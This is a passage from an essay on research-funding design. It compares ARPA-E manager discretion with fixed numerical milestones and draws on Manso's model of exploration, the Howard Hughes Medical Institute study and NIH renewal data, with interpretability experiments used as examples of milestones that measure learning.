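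The outputs are also proxies, as Goldstein and Kearney acknowledge. In the Physics Today article *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, Goldstein says that start-ups funded by the agency patented at twice the rate after their award. That is decent evidence of inventiveness, but a company can patent a battery that nobody manufactures.

ARPA-E mainly hopes for a few enormous successes, which are too rare for a count of them to be a useful measure. Azoulay and colleagues argue that nobody can measure an agency's rate of finding one-in-a-thousand ideas soon enough to help politicians decide whether to keep funding the agency. If one project in 1,000 transforms an industry, a group of 165 has an 85% chance of containing none. Managers who were twice as good at finding such projects would still have a 72% chance of funding none.

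Research elsewhere gives reasons both to trust and to distrust managers who overrule a score. The National Academies cite a study of US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants in which a peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents, so a manager who ignores scores may discard useful information. They also cite a hiring study in which employees whom managers hired despite low test scores tended to leave sooner. However, a randomised study found that reviewers systematically mark down highly novel proposals, a bias that a good manager could correct.

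All of this concerns choosing projects, but managers may find it harder to stop projects they have publicly backed. ARPA-E allows a rough check, because its managers usually stay about three years and 70% of projects changed manager at least once. If managers protected their own choices, their successors should have ended more of them. The National Academies found no significant relationship between a change of manager and early termination, but ARPA-E ended so few projects early that the analysis could easily have missed one.

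Discretion lets a funder respond to events that no milestone anticipated, as ARIA did when it called off its £18 million award. It also leaves more room for favouritism. ARPA-E recruits managers mainly by word of mouth, and 29 of the 32 that the National Academies studied were men. A manager from a small field will often be judging former colleagues and possible future employers, though this doesn't show that anyone favoured friends. Short terms give managers less reason to build a safe record, but also mean that they have usually left by the time anyone knows whether they were right.

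### Asking what the team learned

At ARPA-E's quarterly meetings, staff try to find out what a team has learned as well as whether it met its milestones. The National Academies connect this kind of approach with the economist Richard Nelson, who suggested in 1962 that uncertain research should focus more on learning than on achieving results.

Almost any failure teaches somebody something. The National Academies retell a story in which a friend sympathised with Thomas Edison over more than 9,000 unsuccessful battery experiments, and Edison replied that he now knew "several thousand things that won't work". A team that had wasted its grant could say the same, so the funder has to specify beforehand what it wants the team to find out.

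A funder can require a decisive experiment, in which rival views predict different results and the funder would act differently depending on the result. The team passes if it runs the experiment properly, whatever the outcome. For example, researchers who compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary classifiers on 113 datasets found that the autoencoders did not beat the standard methods, which was valuable for other researchers to know. They would have failed a milestone of "beat the standard methods" but met one of "find out whether sparse autoencoders beat the standard methods".

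Another way is to require a validated metric, which is a measure delivered with evidence about whether it tracks the goal. For interpretability, such a milestone might read:

By month 12, the team will propose a score for written explanations of a model's features and find out whether the score deserves trust.

1. Before testing begins, the team gives the funder its scoring code and a written prediction of every result.
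2. A separate group runs the code on five trained language models and on copies of them with random weights.
3. The group selects 100 explanations with high scores and 100 with low scores. People who haven't seen the scores use each explanation to predict whether switching the feature off will change the model's answer to a new question.
4. The group reports how often the predictions were right for high-scoring and low-scoring explanations, and whether scores were lower for the random models.
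5. The team passes if the tests followed the plan and it publishes all the results, even if the score turns out to be useless.

This milestone still contains numbers, but they determine how informative the experiment is, and payment doesn't depend on which answer it gives. If predictions were right 50% of the time for low-scoring explanations and 75% for high-scoring ones, a sample of this size would have about a 96% chance of detecting the difference. If higher-scoring explanations do lead to better predictions, the funder could use the score in an ordinary milestone in the next phase, and if they don't, the funder knows not to pay anyone to raise it.

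A team has no reason to inflate the result if its funding continues after a negative answer. If the project would end because its score failed, the team still has a motive to inflate the result. It could also propose an experiment whose outcome everyone already knows. A funder could guard against this by asking outside researchers to predict the result. If they are all 95% confident of the same outcome and their confidence is justified, the experiment will surprise them only about one time in 20.

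Someone also has to judge whether the experiment was fair, so a persuasive team still has an advantage. ARPA-E's record provides little evidence of how well such reviews work, because its staff combine questions about learning with ordinary technical milestones.

### Funding people for long enough to fail

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, would almost certainly fail. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and it worked. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize in 2007 for the work that followed. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) opens with this story and notes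 that, by Capecchi's account, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he had not produced strong data in time.

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models the choice Capecchi faced. A researcher works for two periods and can use a familiar method or a new one. The familiar method succeeds with a known probability p. The new method has a lower expected chance at first, q, but if it succeeds once, its expected chance rises to r, which is higher than p. If it fails, the researcher goes back to the familiar method. Trying the new method first produces at least as many successes on average if

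q ≥ p − p(r − p) ÷ (1 + r − p)

With p = 0.8 and r = 0.95, the new method is worth trying if q is at least about 0.70, even though it is then more likely than the familiar one to fail in the first period.

The funder can't see which method the researcher is using. If it rewards early success, it encourages the familiar method. Manso proves that the cheapest contract that gets the researcher to explore pays nothing for an early success alone but rewards two successes in a row. A researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

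Sometimes the funder should even pay for an early failure. Suppose q is 0.7 in the same example. A first-period failure is 0.3 ÷ 0.2, or 1.5, times as likely with the new method as with the familiar one. Two successes in a row are (0.7 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8), or only 1.04, times as likely. The failure is therefore better evidence that the researcher tried something new, and if the familiar method is tempting enough, the best contract rewards it. (Paying for failure alone would also attract people who do nothing, so the contract needs the reward for repeated success as well.)

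Manso also finds that a series of short contracts can't do this as cheaply, and sometimes can't do it at all. Frequent go/no-go reviews have much the same problem if the funder promises nothing beyond the next one. But he finds that the threat of termination discourages idleness as well as exploration, so it can still be useful where idleness is the bigger problem. Researchers also need prompt feedback, because they can't abandon a failed method until they know it has failed.

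It may be hard to convince people that they are allowed to fail. Manso describes how Bank of America set aside 25 branches to test new services and gave the team running the experiments a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of the experiments failed in the first year, and the team's leader explained that the rest of the bank wouldn't accept them if they failed too often. A failure rate is also very easy to game.

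In a laboratory experiment, Ederer and Manso found that people explored more under a pay scheme that tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success than under fixed wages or ordinary performance pay. Azoulay and his co-authors looked for the same effect among biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, typically appoints investigators for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction whenever they like. If it doesn't renew them, it keeps funding them for two more years. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a particular project.

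The researchers compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied mostly on NIH funding. They left out 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group. They weighted the remaining prize winners to resemble the investigators before their appointment, on measures such as highly cited papers and NIH funding. They then compared how the two groups' output changed afterwards.

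By this method, a Howard Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 97%. The last estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 215%. Investigators also published about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues also counted papers in the least-cited quarter of the whole field, but these scientists had too few of them to give a clear result.

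Selection is the main problem, because the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints people whom an expert panel expects to do exceptionally well. The panel may have noticed promise that didn't yet appear in citations. The appointees' higher rate of flops is some evidence against this explanation, since a panel that only picked future stars would have little reason to choose people who would also fail more often. But the panel could still have been good at finding scientists who were about to take risks anyway.

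The study also cannot separate the effect of long funding from the other benefits of an appointment, which included more money, more prestige and detailed advice from leading scientists. Investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists funded by the NIH. The results may not apply to less accomplished researchers, and the advice might get worse if a funder tried to offer it to thousands of people.

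In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 NIH grant cycles between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including whether a grant's papers were either very highly cited or ignored, and whether the scientist had moved away from earlier work. Depending on the measure, the riskiest tenth of grants were renewed 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points less often than the safest tenth.

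Some of this penalty may be reasonable, as Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge, because a public funder has to show steady results. But among grants that won renewal, the riskier ones produced work that was cited more often in patents, which suggests that reviewers had held them to a higher standard than the likely benefits justified. The study is observational and infers risk partly from how the research turned out. Still, expert panels decide these renewals without a preset numerical milestone, so giving up fixed numbers evidently doesn't make a funder tolerant of risk.

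### The case for a hard number

Someone who accepts all of this could still prefer numerical gates. A threshold that the funder announces in advance applies equally to a stranger and to the manager's old colleague. The team knows what it has to do, and the manager can stop a likeable, eloquent team without winning an argument. Outsiders can also check whether the funder followed its rule.

This matters more when the money is public. Congress told ARPA-E to start projects quickly and "just as quickly terminate or restructure" those that miss their milestones, as quoted in Prysmian's company magazine, *Insight Issue 2* (2022). In their Howard Hughes study, Azoulay and his colleagues concede that the NIH faces political constraints that a private foundation can ignore. They add that funding projects instead of people makes decisions more impersonal and so perhaps easier to defend to Congress.

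Gates also save money that reluctant managers would otherwise spend. Suppose 100 five-year projects include 30 good ones, and the funder holds a single review after two years. Without the review, it pays for 500 project-years and completes 30 good projects, or 16.7 project-years for each. With the three tests from the earlier example, the costs are:

| Review after two years | Project-years paid for | Good projects completed | Project-years per good project |
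|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 30 | 16.7 |
| Sound test | 293 | 24 | 12.2 |
| Gamed test | 407 | 27 | 15.1 |
| Arbitrary test | 350 | 15 | 23.3 |

On these numbers, a gate that many teams can game is still slightly better than letting every project run to the end, but an arbitrary gate is worse. A funder that cannot tell whether its threshold is meaningful may therefore do better to skip the review, unless it has a manager whose judgement is better than chance.

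The table assumes that the gate doesn't affect which projects people attempt. If Manso is right, some researchers will respond to the gate by choosing safer work, and the funder will never see the projects they avoided. This loss is smaller where the work mainly applies known methods. In his model, the best way to encourage that kind of work is ordinary performance pay, with more terminations than would otherwise be efficient. Under Tony Tether, DARPA made heavy use of go/no-go milestones and concentrated on turning discoveries into military technology. The share of its money going to academic researchers fell by half in the same period, although the milestones may not have been the cause.

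A review can also come too early for any number to be useful. In the Howard Hughes study, the investigators and the comparison group produced similar numbers of highly cited papers for the first three years, and the investigators produced more only after four or five. The institute's decisions followed a similar timetable. It ended about 16% of appointments after the first term, with no clear relationship to how much the scientists had published, and 28% of the remainder after the second, when output did make a difference.
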